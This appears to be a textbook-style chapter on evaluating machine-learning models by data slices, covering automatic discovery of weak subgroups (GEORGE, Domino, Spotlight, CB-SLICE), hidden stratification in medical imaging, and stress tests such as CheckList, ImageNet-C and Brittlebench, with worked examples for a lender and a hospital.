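Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble* (2021), present DivExplorer, which examines every slice above a minimum size and reports its divergence, the slice's error rate minus the overall error rate. They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 8.8% as high risk. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 30.8%, a divergence of 22 percentage points.

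DivExplorer divides a slice's divergence among its attributes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Each attribute's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the attributes could be added. In the lender's table, being self-employed adds 10 points if it is added first and 23 if it is added after the photographed document, so its share is 16.5. The photographed document adds 7 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is 13.5. The two shares add up to the full 30 points. In the COMPAS slice, the number of prior offences contributed most, followed by race, while sex contributed little. Shapley values describe how the errors are distributed, but they aren't proof of what caused them.

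An exhaustive search also finds attributes that reduce a divergence. For example, the false positive rate for African-American men was 15.0% overall but 9.7% for those with no prior offences. However, the search produces a long list of overlapping slices. PyPI's *DivExplorer* page describes an option that removes a slice when a simpler one diverges almost as much. *Divisi* (2025) shows the overlaps on an interactive map and lets the user re-rank the slices. In a study with 13 practitioners, it helped uncover surprising patterns.

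The more combinations a program examines, the more false alarms it can produce. *AutoSlicer* (2022) limits the number of attributes in a combination and sets a p-value threshold and a minimum size. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because their minimum size is typically large and people inspect the results. This is reasonable for millions of rows, since the usual minimum is 1% of the data. With 3,000 test cases, however, the minimum is 32, and a search through thousands of combinations will almost certainly find some that perform badly by chance. The lender should use a confirmation set to check any combinations the search finds.

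These programs can also work on images and text if someone has recorded facts about each case, but they can't find a slice that depends on a fact nobody recorded. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses SliceLine with attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden.

### Slices for language-model systems

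Test data for a language-model system is often free text with few recorded attributes. The lender might want to score its customer-service assistant on messages from people behind on their payments, but have no column that identifies them. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, present SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label each example by a criterion the user writes. They report that it produces accurate slices at low cost and reliably identifies those on which a model performs poorly.

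The labels still need checking, especially for rare slices. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are about late payments, and the labelling model finds 45 of them but also includes 5% of the rest, or about 48 messages. More than half of the resulting slice is about something else. If the assistant's true accuracy is 60% on late payments and 95% on everything else, its measured accuracy on the slice will be about 78%. Reading a sample of the labels, both positive and negative, would reveal the problem.

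Slices are also useful for regression tests, which rerun old cases to see whether a change has broken anything, such as when the lender changes a prompt or switches to a new model. In ordinary software, one new failure usually means a fault, but a language model may fail a case by chance. It may also get worse on some cases while improving overall, which the overall average can hide. Comparing slices before and after the change is a compromise between looking at single cases and relying on the average, but rerunning all of them can be expensive.

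### Choosing which slices to rerun with CASPER

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which slices to check first. They tested it on a program that lets a language model fix software bugs, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects.

CASPER starts with a full run of the old version. It uses the logs to calculate ten measurements of how the system worked on each issue, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and whether it edited the same files as the human fix. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, then divides the issues into slices. It looks for slices whose issues have similar measurements and are either mostly solved or mostly unsolved. The slices in the study had between 5 and 19 issues.

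After a change, the new version runs on one to four issues from each slice. Classifiers trained on earlier changes use the difference in failures and the share of the slice tested to predict whether the slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. CASPER puts the slices predicted to have got worse at the top of the list. Within each of the three categories, it ranks slices by how much the logs changed the predicted chance of success.

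The researchers tried two model changes and two prompt changes. They measured how quickly each ranking found the slices that had worsened, using the area under a curve of slices found against slices inspected. The last two columns show CASPER's improvement over a random order.

| Change | Issues solved | Slices that got worse | Gain, 1 issue per slice | Gain, 4 issues per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
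| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% | 46% |
| First prompt change | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% | 43% |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% | 44% |

The second prompt change raised the overall score by almost 25 points, yet a fifth of the slices got worse. That supports looking at slices, but Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression, even one extra failure in a slice of five. Because CASPER favours slices with uniform outcomes, many began with every issue solved and could not improve. If a system has a 90% chance of solving each of five such issues, an unchanged version would fail at least one 41% of the time. The researchers turned off random sampling to reduce this effect. A better check would be to rerun the old version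 and count how many of its slices appear to get worse.

The gains over a random order are also somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 12 variants of the ranking and reported the one that did best for each change. For the switch between Claude models, with three issues per slice, the worst variant did worse than a random order. A random order also makes no use of the results from the issues that CASPER has just run, which at four per slice make up over 40% of the test set. Ranking the slices by the change in failures on those issues would have been a more demanding comparison.

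CASPER's slices group issues by how the system behaved rather than by topic, so a developer still has to work out what the issues in a bad slice have in common. The method needs detailed logs, and applying it to the lender's assistant would require new measurements. The lender could use a ranking like this to decide how to divide a limited budget among its less critical slices, and still rerun the slices it named in advance after every change.

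## Finding weak slices that nobody has labelled

If the lender's model fails mainly on payslips with handwritten corrections, and no column records handwriting, a search of recorded attributes will miss the problem. Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses on which a model performs very differently.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The best-known example of this problem is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues. They examined a network that detects conditions in CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. Zech and colleagues had warned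 that a model might learn to detect these drains. A radiologist then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible.

The network's ROC AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. The network did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

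Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, but part of this difference comes from the groups' unequal sizes. If the same false alarms count against both groups, precision in the smaller group, without a drain, would be about 0.69 even if the network detected both equally well.

Other datasets had similar gaps. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones, although there were only 38 of those. Another network, tested on MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Rarity can't explain this difference, because joint disease was about four times as common as implants. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, and only 60% of the joint disease had originally been labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to matter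 clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

An experiment with everyday photographs isolated the effect of rarity by removing three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on marine mammals fell by 4 points, but accuracy on dolphins fell by 14.

Experts can list and label subclasses in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. Reviewing a model's errors, as the radiologist did, depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, on the networks' internal features. When it grouped the collapsed lungs, 17% had drains in one group with many errors, and 84% had them in another with few errors. On MURA it failed, and the groups had nearly equal shares of implants (29% and 26%).

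### How automatic discovery works

Later methods mostly follow the same steps. A network turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. A program uses the embeddings and the model's errors to form groups, and a person or another model describes what each group has in common. The description is only a guess about where the model fails, so the evaluator has to collect new examples that fit it and measure the model's accuracy on them.

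The embedding can come from the model under test or from a separate one. The tested model's features show what it uses to make predictions, but they may omit a property a person would notice. A separate model may represent that property more clearly, but the property may be unrelated to the errors.

### GEORGE

GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues presented in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020, revised 2022), takes the activations of the second-to-last layer of the network under test, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. It uses these activations because the model's prediction depends only on them. If two subclasses had identical distributions of activations, the model would do equally well on both, so a large accuracy gap means that the activations must separate the subclasses to some degree.

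To choose the number of clusters, GEORGE uses the silhouette score. For each example it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 indicate well-separated clusters. Because standard clustering often missed small groups, GEORGE also splits the clusters further and keeps the new pieces that appear to be genuine.

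The lowest accuracy on any cluster then estimates the lowest accuracy on any true subclass. The table compares the two for models trained in the ordinary way, on datasets whose subclasses the researchers knew but hid from GEORGE.

| Dataset and task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA: blond or not | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
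| Altered MNIST: digit below 5 or not | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

Measuring accuracy on each cluster revealed a serious problem in the first two datasets but understated it. In CelebA, where the weak subclass was blond men, the matching cluster contained at least 88% of them, but as few as 14% of its members were blond men, and the other members raised its accuracy. Clustering embeddings from BiT, the large image model mentioned earlier, raised that 14% to 93%, but GEORGE did better with the tested model's own features on the other datasets.

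GEORGE can also retrain the model to reduce loss on the cluster where it is highest, the same objective that Kim and colleagues later used with TabPFN-3. This raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. With BiT embeddings, GEORGE reached 87.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.3% for training with the true subclass labels.

Retraining brought no clear gain on a collection of skin-lesion images, but the clusters revealed a difficult subclass that matters to doctors. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE had no access to the biopsy records, but in 70% of runs it also separated out a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions.

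### Domino and Spotlight

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use embeddings from a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups. It chooses the groups to maximize

Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ pⱼ × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

Here pⱼ is group j's share of the data, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. The setting γ controls how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

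Suppose a classifier answers "not a car" for a photograph of a car. The photograph could belong to either of two equally large groups, A and B, and 90% of the examples in each are cars. The classifier answers "not a car" for 80% of group A and 10% of group B, but the photograph's embedding fits group B ten times better. With γ = 1, the odds of group A to group B are 0.9 × 0.8 to 10 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.72 to 0.90, so the photograph has a 44% chance of belonging to group A. With γ = 2, the chance rises to 86%. A higher γ therefore gives groups with more uniform errors but less similar contents.

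Domino describes each group with the text whose embedding is nearest to it. When the Domino team examined a popular image classifier, two of the groups suggested that the classifier had trouble with racing cars and with cars photographed from the inside. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a Formula 1 broadcaster would care about the errors on racing cars, while a self-driving car company might not care about the errors on interiors.

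Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one region of the model's final hidden layer where the average loss is high. An example at position xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × |xᵢ − μ|², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it narrower. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without the minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst example. To find the next region, the program reduces the losses of examples it has already covered and searches again.

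A Spotlight region can include several classes, whereas GEORGE only splits existing classes. Spotlight's search took less than a minute per region in the main experiments. On Amazon reviews, the first region it found contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. Reading the model's worst mistakes would probably not have revealed this problem, because the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. Results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were less clear.

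### Scoring the methods on planted slices

On real data, nobody knows all of a model's weak slices, so researchers can't count how many a method misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore planted slices in datasets with detailed annotations and hid those annotations from the discovery methods. They made some subclasses rare, at 1% to 10% of their class. In other cases, they made an attribute correlate with the label or mislabelled up to 30% of a subclass. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the planted slice was more than 10 points lower than elsewhere.

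A trained model may have weak slices besides the planted one, and a method that finds one of those would appear to have failed. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. They used 1,235 settings in total, covering photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity.

Precision at 10 is the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. If the planted slice is blond men and eight of the ten examples are blond men, the precision is 0.8. Each planted slice gets the score of its best match among the discovered slices, and the final score is the average over the planted slices. A user has no known slices to match against and may have to inspect every discovered slice. The metric also ignores examples ranked below the tenth, so a method can score 1 while finding only a small part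 of a large slice.

Domino found 36% of the slices that researchers had created to be weak, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its description matched the slice's name exactly in 35% of settings. Using embeddings shared by images and text, instead of the tested model's own activations, improved precision at 10 by 15 points. Because Domino missed most of the weak slices, a search that finds none is poor evidence that a model has no hidden weaknesses.

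### Using named concepts

The method in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named properties, or concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that would most change the predictions if their values changed. It clusters the misclassified examples by the model's scores for those concepts, then lists the concepts that best explain each cluster.

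The table shows each method's precision at 10 in finding weak slices. All the methods searched the same concept bottleneck models, which Konforti and colleagues trained in two separate stages.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
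| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in this comparison because the models were trained on concepts that included the attributes defining the weak slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. An evaluator with those labels could search them directly with SliceLine. The comparison shows that CB-SLICE uses relevant concepts well, but not that it finds weaknesses nobody thought to label. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the concepts are incomplete or noisy.

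Its explanations can still help an evaluator see why a model fails, which a list of weak groups doesn't show. In MNIST-Sum, one slice consisted of images in which the model had read the right-hand digit 3 as a 2, a fault the researchers had not planted. In another, the model had recognized both digits but added them incorrectly because that combination was rare in training. The first fault calls for more varied images of 3s, and the second for more examples of the rare combination.

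### Spending a few human labels

Someone who has noticed one mistake can also use a program to look for similar ones. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ijner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is farther north than London. The program might then suggest asking whether to go north or south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person could confirm that both answers treat the colder city as the more northern one. The program uses each such judgment to choose the next example to show.

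The researchers tested the idea on online comments, using internal features from Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model. The program learned to recognize human-defined slices, such as comments about women or comments that readers disagreed with. It generally learned faster from labels for the examples with the least certain predictions than from labels for random examples. For the "disagree" slice, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, while a simpler classifier needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. Slices about identity needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share words. The "disagree" and "sad" slices were harder to learn.

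The 85.8% measures how well the program recognizes members of the slice, not how well Llama does on them. It is also hard to interpret without the slice's size, because a program that never put a comment in a small slice would still score well. As with SemSlicer's labels, the lender should check a sample of the program's labels before measuring its assistant's accuracy on the slice.

### Do discovered slices give people correct beliefs?

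The main objection to slice discovery is that a convincing group of errors can suggest a weakness that isn't there. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They recruited 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning and gave them slices from a model that detects objects in photographs. Of the 60 slices, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's mistakes. Each student looked at the top 20 images of 12 slices and wrote down where the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

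To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched for images that matched its description and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the student's description, out of 20 |
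|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's improvement over random mistakes was statistically significant. The students also found slices from both programs easier to describe, but an easily described slice was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about the two programs' slices. All three students agreed on what a slice showed in only 25% of cases, and in 30% they gave three different answers.

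Johnson and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the programs select for errors. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza and the model fails on 15 of them. A program could put those 15 in one slice, and a person would conclude that the model can't recognize broccoli on pizza, although it does so 85% of the time. The images used to check the hypotheses appear to have come from the same pool that the programs had searched. If some had also been shown to participants, the study would overstate how often the hypotheses hold on new data.

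The study used 15 students and one small image model, so it doesn't show how often experts would be misled. A doctor looking at X-rays might do better, and a less strict threshold than 20 points would count more hypotheses as correct. Still, the study is good evidence against judging a discovery method by how coherent its slices look, as many earlier papers did.

One approach is to generate hypotheses about where a model fails and test them. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a condition on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. On real failures that experts had sorted into slices, GH-ESD's precision at 10 for object detection was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier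 method.

This addresses the broccoli problem because the program considers correctly detected objects as well as errors. However, its standard test looks for the steepest rise in any of many small windows of data, some of which may contain only five objects, so chance alone could produce a steep rise. The researchers also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation. The benchmark is easier than real use because they corrected all the model's errors outside the expert-defined slices. They did not test whether GH-ESD gives people more accurate beliefs, so Johnson and colleagues' objection still applies until someone checks the results on new cases.

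### Monitoring chest X-ray and skin-lesion models

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, a 2025 study from the medical imaging conference MICCAI, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues adapted Domino to monitor models in use. They removed the true labels from its formula so that it could assign new patients to groups before anyone knew their diagnoses. They formed 15 groups on validation data, then measured accuracy in the same groups on separate test data.

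In a controlled experiment, two kinds of mark were added to chest X-rays, and only one was treated as recorded. Dividing the images by the recorded mark missed most of the accuracy gap, while Domino found groups that revealed it. On unaltered chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% on some of Domino's groups and about 90% on most. Accuracy varied much less between groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and other illnesses. Among skin lesion images, Domino found a group of 738 on which the model was right only 5% of the time.

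That last figure is less alarming than it looks. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so a model that classified them all as malignant would be right 2.3% of the time. The group therefore probably consists mostly of lesions the model flagged as malignant. Domino's formula still gave the model's predictions a high weight. Precision tends to be low when a disease is rare, and users of a screening tool might accept that in order to catch the 17 cancers.

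The comparison with groups based on recorded attributes, such as age and sex, was also uneven. The researchers formed these groups without using the model's predictions. They also averaged each image's results over all its recorded attributes, which narrows the range of results. Splitting the age and sex groups by predicted class would have been fairer. The controlled experiment is better evidence that slice discovery can reveal a hidden cause. A hospital could track how many patients fall into each group without waiting for diagnoses, but it would need diagnoses to measure accuracy.

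### Confirming a slice on new cases

Suppose a discovery program gives the lender a group of 40 photographed payslips, 24 of which the model misread. A reviewer notices handwriting on most of the group. The lender should first turn this observation into a rule that doesn't mention the model's errors, such as "at least one pay figure is handwritten". Two people should then apply the rule separately to the same 50 payslips. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague to test.

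The lender then collects new payslips that fit the rule and a comparison set that doesn't, both from the same period and type of applicant. Whoever selects them should not see the model's answers. A similarity search, like the one in the user study, saves time when the slice is rare. But it favours typical examples, so the lender should also look through some payslips at random.

Suppose the model reads 150 of 200 new handwritten payslips correctly (75%) and 184 of 200 others (92%). The difference is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 24. The model is worse on handwritten payslips, but the weakness is much milder than the 40% accuracy in the original group suggested. If the lender tests several rules, it should correct for multiple comparisons as it would for slices chosen in advance.

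The cases that contradict the rule can help improve it. If 80 of the 200 handwritten payslips have faint handwriting and the model reads only 44 of those correctly, its accuracy is 55% on faint handwriting and 88% on the rest. "Faint handwriting" may be a better description, but the lender arrived at it by looking at these 200 payslips, so it needs to be tested on another new set of payslips. If the gap appears again, the lender can start recording whether a payslip has faint handwriting and add that slice to those it checks after every change.

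## Stress-testing by altering inputs

Collecting 80 payslips with faint handwriting takes time, and some conditions are too rare to find examples of. An evaluator can instead alter ordinary inputs, for example by fading the ink in a clear photograph. These stress tests show how a model responds to a problem when the rest of the input stays the same, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs in use.

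### Four kinds of test

Each test needs a rule for how, if at all, the prediction should change when the input is altered. Here f(x) is the prediction for the original input, f(x′) is the prediction for the altered one, and t is a small tolerance.

| Test | Example for the lender | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Change the applicant's first name | f(x′) is within t of f(x) |
| Directional | Double the applicant's debts | Predicted risk does not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − t |
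| Unit test | Write a payslip with pay of $3,000 and deductions of $800 | The answer is the known one, $2,200 |
| Corruption at rising severity | Blur a photographed payslip more and more | Accuracy stays above a set floor up to the worst blur expected in use |

Invariance and directional tests don't need labels, because they compare two predictions by the same model. The lender could run them on this week's applications, a year before it learns who defaulted. But a model that gives every applicant a 10% risk of default would pass both, so the lender also needs tests with known answers.

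### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method for testing natural language models that combines the first three kinds of test and borrows from software testing. The tester uses templates to fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are kinds of test. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 200 sentences from 5 negations, 4 verbs and 10 things.

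They applied CheckList to commercial programs that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and to research models including RoBERTa. An invariance test counted as failed only if the predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
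| Unit: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

The commercial results are from November 2019. RoBERTa was right on 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 30.2% of the tests in which neutral words separated the negation from the positive word it applied to. The failure rates depend on the templates, so they aren't estimates of how often a program misclassifies real reviews.

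A Microsoft team spent about five hours using CheckList on a product it had already tested extensively and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In another study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, these averages are rough, but most of the benefit seems to come from the list, which takes almost no effort to copy.

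### A set of tests for a table

Suppose a hospital predicts sepsis from a table that includes each patient's weight, lactate level and route of admission.

| Alteration | Kind of test | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change a weight of 80 kg to 176.37 lb, along with the unit label | Invariance | Risk changes by no more than 0.001 |
| Reorder the columns, along with their headings | Invariance | Risk is identical |
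| Blank the lactate result in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of records | Rising severity | ROC AUC stays above the hospital's floor at the highest rate it expects |
| Enter "air ambulance", a route absent from the training data | Unit test | The system reports an unknown category and treats the field as blank |

The unit change tests the whole system, because a decision tree receives the number without its unit label and other software has to convert it. The evaluator shouldn't round the new figure, because 176 lb is 79.8 kg, which could fall on the other side of a split at 80 kg from the original weight. Changing the number without the label isn't an invariance test, because the record would then describe a patient who weighs 176 kg.

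If reordering the columns changes a decision tree's prediction, the software is probably matching columns by position and might be reading ages as weights. A language model that receives the table as text can also be sensitive to the column order itself.

Blanking a field removes information, so the prediction may rightly change. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so a missing result can signal lower risk. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy over many labelled records instead of requiring each prediction to stay the same. It can compare the model with a second one trained without the lactate column. If the first model is less accurate than the second when every lactate result is blank, it is handling blanks badly, perhaps by reading them as zero.

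### ImageNet-C

Tests at rising severity became standard in image recognition through ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet photographs. It has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, simulated snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. For each kind, the corruption error compares a model with AlexNet, an early image network:

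CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from each of its terms.

Suppose a model's error rates are 25%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 75%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is 225/350, or 64%. If their error rates on clean images are 20% and 40%, subtracting these from each rate gives a relative corruption error of 125/150, or 83%. The model makes about 36% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it also has much of this advantage on clean ones.

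The real results showed the same pattern. ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7% but a relative error of 105.0%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Larger networks did better on both measures, with ResNeXt-101 scoring 62.2% and 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released an invariance test, ImageNet-P, made of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When only the scale changed, ResNet-18's prediction changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

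### Reading a severity curve

Averaging a model's scores over five severities hides the severity at which it stops working. For example, if the lender compares two models on blurred test payslips, their average scores won't show how much blur makes each one fail.

| Severity of blur | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 92% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 61% | 34% |
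| Accuracy of model B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Share of real photographs | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The lender plots the curves with accuracy on the vertical axis and blur on the horizontal axis. Blur should be measured in a physical unit, such as pixels, because severity levels are arbitrary and a large step between two of them can look like a collapse in accuracy. A horizontal line marks the lowest acceptable accuracy, say 80%.

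Model A falls by 4 points between severities 2 and 3, then by 25 points between 3 and 4. It crosses the 80% line at about 3.2. Testing more levels between 3 and 4 would locate the drop more precisely. Model B declines steadily and crosses the line earlier, at about 2.8.

Weighted by the share of real photographs at each blur level (the last row of the table), accuracy is 91.0% for model A and 86.5% for model B. Model B has the higher unweighted average over the five blurred levels, 78% to 72%, but very few real photographs are that blurred. The lender should probably choose model A and ask applicants for a new photograph when the blur exceeds severity 3.

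A model's predicted probabilities can also get worse without a matching drop in accuracy. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French text, Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy with many keyboard typos than with few, while its log-loss rose. Plotting log-loss alongside accuracy would reveal such a decline.

### A set of tests for a sensor series

Suppose a hospital measures the temperature of a vaccine refrigerator every minute, and a model raises an alarm if it forecasts a temperature above 8°C within the next hour. SimpleTimeBench's generated series can be used as unit tests for the model's forecasts. The tests below cover faults in the data.

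| Alteration | Kind of test | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 5, 10, 20 and then 40 minutes of readings | Rising severity | Alarms are late by no more than the length of the gap |
| Convert readings and alarm limit to Fahrenheit, with the label | Invariance | The same alarms at the same times |
| Keep one reading in five | Invariance | The same alarms, at most five minutes later |
| Repeat one reading for 30 minutes | Unit test | The system reports a sensor fault |

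Many forecasting models normalize their input, which makes a temperature series identical in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a system fails when the input is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the problem is therefore probably in the surrounding software, such as an alarm limit still set to 8 instead of 46.4. If the unit changes halfway through the series without a label, the readings jump from 5 to 41, and the system should report a fault.

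If readings come every five minutes instead of every minute, a model set to forecast 60 steps ahead would forecast five hours instead of one, so the system has to reduce the horizon to 12 steps. A door that opens for three minutes may leave no trace in the remaining readings. The evaluator should exclude events that leave no trace from this test, because no model could detect them.

When a test simulates a stuck sensor by repeating one reading, the evaluator should compare the model's forecasts with the original readings. Against the altered series, a model that keeps forecasting the repeated value will look perfect even if the refrigerator is warming. A working sensor may also repeat a value for several minutes, so the hospital should check its records for the longest normal run of repeated values before deciding when to report a fault.

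### Altered text and current language models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test of language models, alters questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways intended to preserve their meaning. The table shows how many points of accuracy four of the eight models lost.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or lines around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrasing |
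|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst alteration of each type on each benchmark, so typical losses are smaller. Claude lost about 2% on MMLU from typos alone. It had the lowest average loss of the eight models, but GPT-5 lost more on average than three of the six open models, so a stronger model isn't necessarily less sensitive. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss on three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may give different results.

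A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The ranking is easy to change, because six models form 15 pairs and one swap between two models with close scores is enough.

Romanou and colleagues also report that alterations account for about half of the variance in most open models' results. They split the variance of the right and wrong answers, scored 1 and 0, into two parts:

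total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

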